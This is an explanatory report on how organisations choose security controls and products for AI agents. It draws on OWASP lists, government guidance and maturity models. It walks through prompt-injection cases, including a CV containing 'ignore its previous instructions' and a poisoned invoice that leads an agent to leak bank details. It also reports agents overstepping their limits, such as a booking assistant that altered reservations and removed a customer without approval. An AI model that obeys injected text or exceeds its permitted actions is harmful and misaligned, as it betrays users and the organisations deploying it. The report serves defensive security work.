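# Choosing security for AI agents: how buyers match framework requirements to vendor products

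## What the buyer decides, and from which documents

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. It can look up an account, change a booking or pay an invoice, whereas a chatbot produces text for someone to read. Businesses that buy or build agents have to secure them. They can buy security products and consult documents such as lists of threats, sets of controls, specifications, maturity scales and certificates. Buying well is difficult largely because different bodies wrote these documents for different purposes.

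*The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. KPMG's US survey for the third quarter of 2026 found a higher share, 62%, but used a looser measure that also counts organisations still building or testing agents.

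A hypothetical insurer has two agents. Agent A is hosted, meaning that it runs on its vendor's infrastructure and the insurer controls neither its code nor its network. It answers policyholders' questions and can issue refunds. The insurer builds Agent B itself. Agent B reads the claims database and emails staff and claimants. It connects to the database and the mail system through MCP servers, which are programs that give agents access to tools. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common protocol for connecting agents to tools and data.

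### From a request to an action

The language model inside an agent produces text and never accesses a database directly. Some of that text is a tool call, which is a request to an outside system containing the tool's name and the values to use. The code around the model, called the orchestration layer, passes the request to the tool under some set of credentials. The tool's result is then added to the model's input, and the model produces the next step.

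Suppose a claims handler asks Agent B to summarise the week's storm claims and mail the summary to the team leader. Agent B retrieves the claims from the database, writes the summary and calls the mail tool. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) describes the same sequence for a sales report and warns that an attacker can manipulate any step: the user's request, the model's reasoning, or the data the tools return.

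This attack is usually called prompt injection. Text in a message, document or tool output makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may follow that line as a command instead of treating it as data.

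Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by guaranteeing that the database engine never treats a user's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. A model takes in its developer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts the next token, with no internal boundary between the two. Researchers try to add the distinction by training models to favour instructions over data or by labelling the data, which lowers the odds of a successful attack. David C thinks prompt injection may never go away in the way SQL injection mostly has, and that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

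### Why valid credentials are not enough

A claimant could upload a repair invoice to the insurer with a hidden instruction to collect other claimants' bank details and email them to a specified address. Agent B would process the invoice, query the database and send the email.

The insurer's existing controls have little to detect. Agent B logs in with its own valid credentials, and the access list permits it to read claims and send e-mail, which it does routinely. The firewall filters traffic at the edge of the network, but Agent B is already inside. The gateway in front of the database checks identity and the rate of requests, and both are normal. The log system records the query and the e-mail only after they happen. Errico argues that these tools check actions one at a time, whereas the breach lies in the combination. Reading customer data and then immediately e-mailing an outside recipient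 may be theft, even though each action is allowed.

Security people call this pattern the confused deputy. Someone with fewer privileges tricks a highly privileged program into using its privileges for them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives an example from procurement. An organisation gives an agent broad access to its finance systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit log contains only entries under a trusted agent's name, so the fraud takes longer to find. Ian Molloy of IBM says in CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic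 Identity and Security Research* (2026) that "credentials can be correct while outcomes are still harmful".

The old controls are still useful, and Errico, who is proposing a new category of security system, has some reason to make the gap look wide. A plain mail rule, with no AI in it, would have stopped the theft above by letting Agent B write only to colleagues and to the address on the claim in hand. CoSAI, an industry coalition, and the six agencies both want organisations to extend the security systems they already have. But someone has to foresee each route by which data could leak. CoSAI considers it an unsolved problem when an agent assembles something sensitive from harmless-looking sources, since no single item would set off a conventional leak filter.

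Agents also do harm without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an AI assistant in Australia altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not undo the removal. Such cases may be common. The National's *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (2026) reports that 80% of chief information officers in the United Arab Emirates had seen an agent act against business intent or policy while staying within its technical limits, as the gym assistant did. Dataiku, which sells an AI platform, commissioned the survey, so the number deserves some caution.

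### Three decisions

The insurer has to decide which agent to buy or build, which security product to use with it, and how much autonomy and access to give it. It can easily confuse these decisions, for example by assuming that buying a good security product settles how much access the agent should have.

Whether the insurer buys or builds an agent determines who can change it later. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give separate advice to developers, vendors and operators of agents. The insurer is both developer and operator of Agent B, so it can give the agent its own identity, require human approval at chosen points, and decide what to log. It is only the operator of Agent A, so it can ask the vendor whether those features exist and look elsewhere if the answer is poor. Building has become more realistic, at least for software in general. In the survey by Tinkoff and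 colleagues, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some product or feature because they could build it. The six agencies also mention the option of simplifying or abolishing a repetitive task instead of automating it.

Some security products for agents look for malicious text on its way into the model. Others perform runtime enforcement, which means they check an action while the agent runs and allow, change or block it before it takes effect. The check happens at a place in the system called the enforcement point. David C gives more weight to fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do than to keeping bad text out, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways and a filter for known phrases will miss most of them. By the same reasoning, a vendor's claim to "stop" prompt injection is a bad sign. A product can only enforce rules where it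 has an enforcement point. The insurer can install one between Agent B and its MCP servers, but for Agent A it depends on what the vendor lets customers connect.

Access means the systems and records an agent can reach, and autonomy means what it may do there without asking anyone. Security teams have long practised least privilege, which limits access to what a task needs. OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, has added "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains this as granting an agent only the minimum autonomy for safe, bounded tasks. Access and autonomy can be limited separately. For example, Agent A might need access to the payment system for every refund but still have to wait for an employee's approval above a certain sum.

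The six agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that rules out both of the insurer's agents, since one pays out money and the other handles claims files. The agencies also describe how an organisation can gradually widen an agent's access and independence as evaluations come in, and withdraw them after failures. They want people, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval, based on each action's likely impact and whether it is reversible.

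Errico notes that agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute, and that overloaded human reviewers start to approve calls without checking them properly. So the insurer has to save human approval for a few important actions and restrict the rest by rule. David C recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, a rule that comes from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While Agent B handles a claimant's invoice, it could then open only that claimant's file, so it could not reach the other claimants' bank details even with the hidden line still in the invoice.

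Firms give agents considerable freedom in practice, though perhaps less than before. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on VentureBeat's monthly surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% of respondents let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Attitudes seldom change that much in a month, and some of the drop may come from differences in who responded. KPMG found that 49% of organisations had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not decide on its own.

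### Five kinds of document

A buyer can learn different things from a document depending on whether it is about a danger, a product, an organisation, or an audited service.

A threat catalogue is a published list of ways that attackers can subvert agents or that agents can fail on their own. The best known is the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025. The insurer can use such a list to name the invoice attack and to check that it hasn't overlooked a whole class of problems. The list doesn't show how likely the attack is in the insurer's own claims department, or whether a given product would prevent it.

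A control framework sets out what the people who build and run a system should do about the dangers. One example is TS 104 223, a standard on baseline security requirements for AI from the European standards body ETSI. David C aligns his advice with this standard, and his recommendations range from training developers to logging tool use. These controls cover an organisation's practices, so an insurer could adopt all of them and still not know which of two logging products to buy.

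A conformance specification for products lists conformance requirements, the behaviours a product must show before its vendor may claim to meet the specification. AARM, Errico's proposal for runtime enforcement, is one example. A buyer can use a specification to ask vendors precise questions, but it doesn't ensure that their answers are true. A product that meets every requirement in the vendor's laboratory may also be unable to monitor what Agent A does on somebody else's servers.

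A maturity model grades how well an organisation governs its systems. OWASP published one, the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, in June 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), a firm plots each agent's deployment type on one axis and the firm's governance on the other, then checks whether the two match. This helps the firm decide how much autonomy to allow each agent, but not which vendor to choose, because a well-governed firm can still buy a bad product.

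Finally, under a certification scheme such as AIUC-1, an assessor audits a vendor's service against set requirements, and the vendor can show customers the certificate. This may be the best outside evidence available for Agent A, since the insurer cannot inspect its internal workings. But the certificate covers only what the assessor examined, at the time of the audit. The insurer has to check the audit's scope to find out whether it included the refund function and the settings the insurer will choose.

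Several bodies have tried to connect these documents with crosswalks, which are tables that link items in one framework to items in another. OWASP's *Agentic AI Security Initiative* page lists one between AIUC-1 and the Top 10, with links in both directions. OWASP's *Resources Library* has a larger one that links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in established frameworks. Crosswalks save a lot of reading, but a link means only that two items cover related subjects. A certificate that covers a requirement in one framework does not prove that a product protects against the linked danger in another.

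### Two meanings of attestation

Buyers will see the word "attestation" used in two largely unrelated senses. In contracts and audits, it means a statement by a vendor or assessor that a product or service meets stated requirements. Its worth depends on who made it, what they examined and how recently.

Cryptographic attestation is a technical check on running software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it to prove that agents are running "expected and unmodified code". Typically, trusted hardware computes a fingerprint of the program as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a protected key. Another system then compares it with the expected fingerprint. The result applies to one program at one moment and does not involve an auditor's opinion.

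Even if an assessor tried dozens of injection attacks on Agent A in the spring, the resulting attestation cannot show that the vendor replaced the software last night. A cryptographic check could detect the replacement, but it would still pass during the invoice attack on Agent B, because prompt injection changes the program's input, not the program itself. If the insurer's contract for Agent A requires only "attestation", the vendor can choose whether to supply the assessor's attestation or the cryptographic one.

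## From a list of threats to a list of requirements

Many buyers will start from the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) compiled with more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology vendors. The ten entries have the codes ASI01 to ASI10, after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. The insurer can't copy an entry straight into a contract, because an entry such as "agent goal hijack" names a kind of attack but doesn't specify what a product has to do about it.

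### The ten entries

| Entry | What goes wrong | What it could look like at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, often through text it reads | A hidden line in a repair invoice tells Agent B to collect bank details |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Agent B e-mails claims files to a stranger |
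| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | An attacker exploits permissions that the agent holds or inherits | Agent B opens files that the claimant behind the invoice could never open |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A third party's model, tool or plug-in is malicious, or someone has tampered with it | A doctored MCP server copies all outgoing mail to an outsider |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs code that serves an attacker | Agent B gains a spreadsheet tool and runs a script from an attachment |
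| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False or malicious data stays in the agent's memory and distorts later work | Agent B "remembers" a fraudulent garage as an approved one |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or intercepts messages between agents | If the insurer connects its two agents, a fake message from Agent A requests a claims file |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and systems | Agent B misreads a policy rule and Agent A issues hundreds of refunds on the strength of it |
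| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person does something harmful because the agent is convincing | A handler approves a message after reading Agent B's fluent but false explanation |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose, sometimes deceptively | Agent B discourages claimants by e-mail to shorten its queue |

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) names an incident for six of its ten threats. The incident for ASI01 is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant silently leak data. The list names no incident for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09. Attacks on messages between agents (ASI07) were perhaps still mostly a forecast when the list came out, although identity abuse (ASI03) was already an old and common problem. OWASP still uses the same codes to classify the cases in its exploit round-up for the third quarter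 of 2026.

The entries overlap. The invoice attack begins as ASI01, becomes ASI03 when Agent B opens other people's files, and ends as ASI02 when it sends the e-mail. The insurer also shouldn't stop after dealing with the first three entries. OWASP has a second list of ten agent risks in AIVSS, its scoring system for agent vulnerabilities, and in December 2025 it asked contributors to rank them by severity. They ranked access control violations highest, but the average scores for all ten risks fell within a band covering 31% of the available range. These experts didn't separate the risks very sharply, and their ranking can't account for what Agent B is connected to.

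### What the longer documents add

OWASP's *Threats and Mitigations* is a longer taxonomy of attacks on agents, revised to version 1.1 to match the Top 10. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, it goes deeper into specific techniques. After picking a Top 10 entry, the insurer would use it to find the variants a test should include. One variant is indirect prompt injection, which arrives in material such as the invoice, so a filter on the window where staff type their requests would miss it.

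MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. *Building an Agentic Enterprise*, an online book, counts 14 agent-specific techniques in ATLAS, including context poisoning, memory manipulation and thread injection. Because ATLAS describes what an attacker does, it is more useful to testers attacking Agent B and analysts labelling what they find in the logs than for comparing two products.

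MAESTRO, from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers. In Agent B's case:

1. Foundation models: the language model.
2. Data operations: the claims records and documents that it retrieves.
3. Agent frameworks: the orchestration code.
4. Deployment and infrastructure: the machines on which it all runs.
5. Evaluation and observability: logs and monitoring.
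6. Security and compliance: identity, policy and other controls that cut across the rest.
7. Agent ecosystem: MCP servers and other outside tools.

The insurer can use MAESTRO to ask where in the system a product works. The stolen bank details pass from the claims records through the orchestration code to the mail tool, and a product that monitors only the model would cover part of that route at most. For Agent A, the same exercise mostly produces questions for the vendor.

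### Writing requirements for Agent B

The insurer can turn these documents into usable requirements in four steps. It draws the agent's data flows, picks the threats that apply, rewrites each threat as a testable behaviour, and names the evidence that would show whether a product meets the requirement.

The drawing has Agent B in the middle and an arrow for everything that goes in or out: the handler's request, the claimant's documents, database records, e-mail, and logs. Google's Agent Risk Map is useful for catching things people forget. It includes the agent's memory, which can carry malicious data from one session into the next or mix up different users' information. It also covers the descriptions that come with third-party tools, since a deceptive one can trick an agent.

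Each arrow needs a note of who can write the text it carries. Claimants write the invoices and also part of the claims database, which includes their own accounts of the damage. So a handler who asks for a summary of the week's storm claims is giving Agent B text from dozens of strangers, even though the request came from a colleague and the data came from the insurer's own system.

For the theft of bank details, ASI01, ASI02 and ASI03 clearly apply. ASI04 applies to any MCP servers that someone else wrote, and ASI06 applies if Agent B keeps any memory between sessions. The insurer can leave out ASI05 as long as Agent B cannot run code, and ASI07 as long as it doesn't communicate with other agents. The insurer should record these reasons so that staff know to reconsider ASI05 if someone later adds a tool that can run code, such as a spreadsheet tool.

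The next step is to word the requirements. "The product shall protect Agent B against goal hijack" is useless because no test could show that a product had failed it. The mail rule from the first section is much better. It allows Agent B to write only to colleagues and to the address on the claim it is handling, which stops mail to a stranger's address. But the attacker here is a claimant, who could ask Agent B to send other claimants' bank details to the address on the attacker's own claim, and the rule would allow that message. The insurer therefore has to limit what Agent B reads as well as where it writes.

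| Requirement | Threats | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| R-a. While Agent B processes a claimant's document, the database returns only that claimant's records | ASI01, ASI03 | Database log after scripted requests for other claimants' files |
| R-b. Once Agent B has read more than one claimant's records in a session, it can send mail only to colleagues, including by Cc and Bcc | ASI01, ASI02 | Mail server log after scripted attempts to read and then send |
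| R-c. If the component that checks outgoing mail fails, the mail waits | ASI02 | The same attempts with that component switched off |
| R-d. The weekly storm summary still reaches the team leader | None | Delivery records for a month of ordinary summaries |

R-d is there because a product that blocked all mail would pass both R-b and R-c. The word "session" weakens R-b. Suppose Agent B reads the bank details on Monday, keeps them in memory, and sends them on Tuesday in what counts as a new session. R-b would not apply, although R-a should already have stopped the agent from reading them. If Agent B has a memory, the insurer also needs to require that restrictions on data stay with the data when the agent stores it. Errico's AARM specification has ready-made wording for some of this.

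The evidence comes from the database and the mail server because a security product's dashboard can show only what the product noticed. In a scripted test, a tester calls the tools directly, in the forbidden order, without going through the language model. If the tester relied on a poisoned invoice alone, the model might ignore the hidden line, no mail would go out, and the product would pass without having blocked anything. The insurer should still try poisoned invoices, but those measure how easily someone can fool the model rather than whether the rule holds once the model has been fooled.

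### Why "covers ASI01" says so little

In the table above, ASI01 needs two requirements and R-b helps against two threats. This is normal because different controls can stop an attack at different stages, and one control can work against several threats. A limit on outgoing mail, for example, works the same whether Agent B sends the message because of a hidden instruction, a poisoned memory or its own bad judgement.

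OWASP had the same problem when it mapped the Top 10 to the AIVSS list. Each of the ten ASI entries has one primary and two secondary counterparts among the ten AIVSS entries, for a total of 30 links. ASI02 and ASI05 share a primary counterpart, tool misuse. ASI10, rogue agents, has no equivalent of its own, because AIVSS treats a rogue agent as the outcome of failures in access control, traceability and goal enforcement.

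Two AIVSS risks are not the primary counterpart of any risk on the other list: agent untraceability, and insecure interaction with critical systems such as production infrastructure or financial controls. Contributors to the OWASP survey ranked the second among the most severe risks, but a buyer who followed only the primary links would miss it.

Vendors use the same codes to describe their products. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* connects ASI01, ASI02, ASI03, ASI04 and ASI06 to its Prisma AIRS product, which, for instance, inspects retrieved data and tool descriptions for signs of poisoning. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* relates the list to Copilot Studio. These mappings are a fine guide to what a product is for, but a scanner that catches half of all hidden instructions and a rule that makes the theft impossible could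 both carry the label "covers ASI01", and vendor directories repeat such labels without the details. The insurer would want to know which variant of the attack the vendor means, where in the system the product acts, with which settings, and how often it fails.

AIVSS does put a number on strength, though a crude one. It starts from a score between 0 and 10 under CVSS, the usual scale for the severity of software flaws, and adds an amount for the agent's own characteristics:

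Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total of the ratings for ten features, such as autonomy, access to tools and memory, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier depends on how mature the known exploits are and defaults to 0.97. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong. Suppose a flaw in Agent B has a CVSS score of 6 and a factor sum of 5. The uplift is (10 − 6) × (5 ÷ 10) × 0.97 = 1.94, so the final score is 7.9 with weak or no mitigation, 6.6 with partial and 5.3 with strong.

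So even the best control lowers the score by only a third, and a control that makes the theft impossible gets the same 0.67 as one that is merely good. An assessor still needs evidence of the kind in the requirements table to decide which of the three grades a product deserves. The formula is useful for deciding which flaws to fix first, but using it to choose between two products that both claim strong mitigation would be a mistake.

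### Crosswalks and what gets lost in them

Crosswalks are supposed to spare a company that already follows an established framework from starting again for agents. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), published on 1 September, links its 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, the EU AI Act and frameworks from ISO and NIST (the US standards institute). An earlier version, the *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, had 41 entries from three lists. The earlier version's summary table gives the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 27001 and MAESTRO the same tick against the agentic Top 10, although the first is a law, the second a management standard and the third a model for analysing threats.

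In April 2026 the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, released companion guides to its CIS Controls, a prioritised set of general security practices. The guides adapt the existing controls to language models, agents and MCP, with one guide for each. If the insurer already uses the CIS Controls, it can keep using them and extend its work on accounts and credentials to the ones Agent B uses to reach its MCP servers. Two security vendors, Astrix and Cequence, co-wrote the guides. Astrix sells protection for agents' credentials and Cequence sells protection for APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other), and the guides emphasise both subjects. That emphasis may be sound, but the insurer should check the guides' priorities against its own data flows.

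The problem with crosswalks is that a control and the threat it is linked to can differ in scope. Suppose a crosswalk links ASI03 to the control on access rights in ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security across an organisation. An auditor would check that the insurer grants, reviews and withdraws access according to a policy. Agent B's broad database account could pass, since a manager approved it and someone reviews it every year. The invoice attack would still work, because the control doesn't cover what an agent does in a few seconds with a properly administered account.

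NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page, which lists mappings to its AI risk framework, warns that a listing doesn't imply that either document comprehensively covers the other. NIST also has a stricter method, described in its report IR 8477. The person making the mapping records whether two items are equal, one contains the other, they only overlap, or they have nothing in common. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) applies this method to NIST's profile for generative AI. The access-rights link above would count as an overlap, and a buyer who saw "overlap" instead of a tick would know to ask which part is missing.

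A high mapping rate is weak evidence that frameworks require the same things, because links are easy to find between documents that all mention access, logging and oversight. Forrester, an analyst firm, reports that 80% of the 39 controls in its AEGIS framework map to at least four of the five major frameworks it considered, and 15 map to all five. It also notes that controls in different frameworks use many of the same words. Chains of links are even less reliable. A product may overlap with an ISO control in one respect while that control overlaps with ASI03 in another, so that the product has no bearing on ASI03.

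Crosswalks can be most useful where they show a missing link. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) crosswalk lists eight priority areas, including agent identity and runtime containment, where that certification scheme may need new or broader requirements. If Agent A's vendor offers an AIUC-1 certificate, the insurer can take its first extra questions from that list.

### The case of the AA labels

Some mappings contain plainer errors. Resilient Cyber's article on AARM maps the specification's requirements to the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, but the codes and names it uses for the ten entries do not appear in OWASP's published list. The article numbers them AA1 to AA10 and calls them Excessive Agency, Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, IAM (identity and access management) Mismanagement, Prompt Injection, Privilege Compromise, Uncontrolled Autonomy, Insecure Outputs, Memory and Context Manipulation,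 Deceptive Behavior, and Opacity and Accountability Gaps.

It is unclear where the AA threats come from. They are not AARM's, since the specification's website, which the Cloud Security Alliance now oversees, lists 11 classes of attack under other names. Precize's *Top 10 threats and mitigation for AI Agents* (2024), an early community project towards an OWASP list, used the similar prefix AAI, but its first entry is about hijacking an agent's authorisation and control. It and AIVSS both include "Agent Memory and Context Manipulation". Prompt Injection and Excessive Agency also appear in OWASP's separate Top 10 for language model applications. The AA list looks like a blend of several lists, but the article has no link that would confirm this.

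The newsletter's author sat on the review board for the Top 10, and Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, written in the week of the launch, uses the official names, so unfamiliarity can't be the explanation. In another case, an online research catalogue tags the same OWASP list with the codes AGT01 to AGT10.

Automation can cause such errors. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* warns that language models can invent categories that look valid to a human reviewer. It adds that a simple automated check against the real list catches them. There is no evidence that this happened with the AA labels.

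If the insurer assumed that AA8 meant ASI08, it would list a control for memory poisoning as protection against cascading failures. It would also leave unexpected code execution and insecure communication between agents out of its requirements, because neither has an AA counterpart. The insurer can prevent these errors in a few minutes by comparing every code and name in a mapping with the publisher's own list.

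Even with correct labels, some links would still be flawed. The article argues that AARM's log of an agent's session makes memory poisoning detectable, because each entry is cryptographically chained to the one before and any later alteration breaks the chain. This would detect an attacker editing the log, but a poisoned invoice is recorded as a new entry, so the chain stays intact. The log would help the insurer reconstruct the attack afterwards, so linking the logging requirement to ASI06 is defensible. To prevent the poisoning, the insurer would need a separate requirement on what Agent B may store in its memory.

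## Using a maturity model to decide what may be deployed

The four requirements for Agent B cover what a product has to do, but not whether the insurer is fit to run the agent at all. That depends on things like who reads the alerts and who may switch the agent off outside working hours. Firms can use OWASP's Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model to help judge this.

### Two axes and three colours

Infosecurity Magazine lists six tiers on the model's deployment axis, which records the kind of agent:

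| Tier | Definition | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| AT0 Shadow AI | Staff adopt AI tools without the organisation's knowledge or approval | A handler connects a personal assistant to the work mailbox |
| AT1 Vendor embedded assistant | The vendor controls it completely and the organisation only uses it | The summary button in the office software |
| AT2 Platform integrated | An AI platform works with the organisation's data but cannot run arbitrary code | Agent A, if the vendor sets it up |
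| AT3 Citizen developer agent | Staff configure flows and prompts without writing code, and the agent acts on real data | Agent A, if the insurer's staff design the refund flow |
| AT4 Code executing agent | The agent writes and runs code with local or cloud privileges | A programmer's coding assistant |
| AT5 Custom in-house agent | The organisation built it and controls its identity, tools and boundaries | Agent B |

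The same account has four levels on the governance axis:

| Level | What the organisation has |
|---|---|
| 0 Unaware and ad hoc | No recognition that agents carry risks of their own, minimal logging, generic handling of incidents |
| 1 Experimentation without guardrails | Pilots without defined limits on autonomy, general AI policies, occasional staged attacks, nobody clearly accountable |
| 2 Policy-defined, human-in-the-loop | Formal policies, human approval for high-impact decisions, a named owner, logs, an inventory of AI components, periodic monitoring |
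| 3 Integrated, continuous oversight | Live dashboards, kill switches that pause agents, software that enforces written policies |

A firm finds the cell where the agent's tier meets the firm's own level. Ariel Fogel of the security company Pillar, who co-led the OWASP report containing the model, sorted the cells into three colours. In green cells, governance matches the deployment. In yellow cells, the security and governance teams may lack full oversight. In red cells, the firm has deployed the agent without the right level of governance, and Fogel advises against operating there. A firm with a mismatch can add controls designed for agents, or cut the agent's permissions and autonomy until its existing controls are enough.

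The tier is a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do, because the tiers mostly record who controls the agent. Agent A, which pays out money, is at AT2 or AT3, while a home-made agent that only books meeting rooms would be at AT5. According to VPNCentral's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, the OWASP report also sorts agents by purpose, such as client-facing or enterprise, and treats autonomy as a separate property that matters in every category. The insurer should therefore note next to each agent's cell the worst thing the agent could do and whether anyone has to approve that action.

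### How many cells there are

Accounts of the model differ on its size. Infosecurity Magazine lists six tiers and four levels, which make 24 cells. A Cloud Security Alliance research note, written with machine assistance, lists nine tiers (AT0 to AT8) and five levels (0 to 4), which make 45.

The longer version is probably right, although machine assistance is a reason for caution. Infosecurity Magazine itself describes a deployment axis that continues to multi-agent and federated systems and a governance axis that ends in adaptive automated enforcement, but none of the tiers or levels it lists fits those descriptions. VPNCentral also lists a Level 4, "adaptive governance", at which a firm continuously adjusts its controls as agents, threats and regulations change. VPNCentral supports the longer version only modestly, because it is a minor outlet and its names for Levels 1 and 2 differ from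 Infosecurity Magazine's.

The edition may matter too. Some early descriptions refer to version 2.0 of the report, but OWASP's current list of guides has *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. The insurer should use the grid in version 2.01 and note the version beside every score. Otherwise, one reader could take "Level 3" to mean the top of the scale and another the second-highest level. Both of the insurer's agents fit within the first six tiers, so the discrepancy would affect their placement only if the insurer connected them into a multi-agent system.

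### What the cells do to the shopping list

Suppose the insurer has a general AI policy, stages an attack on its systems once a year and logs tool calls, but has no written limits on what an agent may do alone and no specific person responsible for Agent B. The insurer is then at Level 1, which is clearly a mismatch for an AT5 agent.

Fogel's examples of what agents need include live baselines of normal behaviour, immediate containment and short-lived credentials. If the insurer chooses to add controls, it would look for an enforcement product to put in front of the MCP servers, plus monitoring that reacts when Agent B suddenly reads far more claims than usual. It can't buy the rest of Level 2, because managers have to write the approval policy and name an owner. Until they do, nobody will be responsible for answering the new monitoring product's alarms.

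The inventory of AI components, often called an AI-SBOM, helps a buyer find out whether an agent uses compromised software. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a case where it would have helped. In March 2026 an automated attacker called hackerbot-claw, which needed no human direction after launch, stole a publishing token and uploaded two backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a software library for calling language models, to the public store for Python packages. An insurer with a current inventory could check within minutes whether Agent B used either version, instead of having its programmers search for them.

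It would be cheaper to cut Agent B's permissions than to buy a product to control outgoing mail. The agent could save its e-mails as drafts for a handler to send, and open only the claim it is working on. The weekly storm summary needs data from many claims, but a scheduled database report could supply it without bank details. The insurer would then need database permissions and some programming, and could put off buying the product.

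Going by the tier definitions, this wouldn't move Agent B out of its cell. It stays at AT5 however little it can do, because the insurer built it. By contrast, a coding agent that lost the ability to run code would leave AT4. The insurer has to keep its own record of why it considers the reduced agent acceptable, because the cell's colour won't show the improvement.

For Agent A, the same exercise changes the choice of vendor. The insurer can leave refunds switched off while it is at Level 1. If it wants them on, it should look for a vendor that lets the insurer require approval for refunds above a set sum, export the logs and stop the agent without the vendor's help. This rules out any vendor without an approval setting, even if its agent gives the best answers.

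### The same insurer on other scales

In *Governing AI Agent Identities*, a post on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, Borah (2026) grades a narrower subject, the accounts and credentials that agents use.

| Stage | What the firm has | What it can answer during an incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Untracked | No inventory or owners, and credentials that never expire | Nothing |
| 2 Discovered | An inventory that goes stale, with no assessment of what each credential can reach | Which credentials exist |
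| 3 Contextualized | An owner, a purpose and measured permissions for each identity, with periodic reviews | Who owns the credential and what it could reach |
| 4 Right-sized | Least privilege, short-lived access and real-time revocation | Whether the action was within scope |
| 5 Governed | Automatic registration, rotation and expiry from the moment of creation | Everything, without manual investigation |

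Suppose the insurer has now reached OWASP's Level 2. It has policies, human approval for large payments, and a chief AI officer responsible for the programme. But during the pilot a programmer copied Agent B's database credential from an existing reporting role, and it still gives access to every claim. The credential is in the inventory, but nobody has assessed its scope. On Borah's scale that is only Stage 2, where the firm has gained visibility but no control, and permissions are as broad as at Stage 1. The invoice attack would expose the whole database.

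The two results lead to different purchases. With only the OWASP score, the insurer might spend its next budget on dashboards to reach Level 3. With Borah's scale, it would fix the credential first. Borah also warns that buyers often make the mistake of choosing a secrets manager, which stores keys safely but doesn't change what an agent holding a key can reach.

Borah sets six conditions for putting any agent into production:

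- The agent has an identity that it shares with nobody.
- The firm names an owner when it creates the identity.
- A stated purpose justifies each permission.
- The credential expires sooner than the firm would typically detect its misuse.
- A complete log records the agent's actions.
- The firm has tested that it can revoke access within seconds.

Stage 4 is the first stage at which all six conditions hold, and Borah tells firms that fail any of them to fix the problem before scoring themselves. Strictly, this means firms at Stages 1 to 3 shouldn't be using the scale yet. The insurer may find a pass-or-fail list of the six conditions more useful than the stages.

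Borah would also report one number, the time between a credential's compromise and the moment it becomes useless, and argues that this time can't be short unless the credential's scope is bounded. That seems wrong, because a firm can cancel a key to the whole claims database as quickly as a key to a single file. In the invoice attack, nobody steals a credential, and Agent B could read the records and send the e-mail before anyone shut it down. The insurer should measure revocation time and scope separately.

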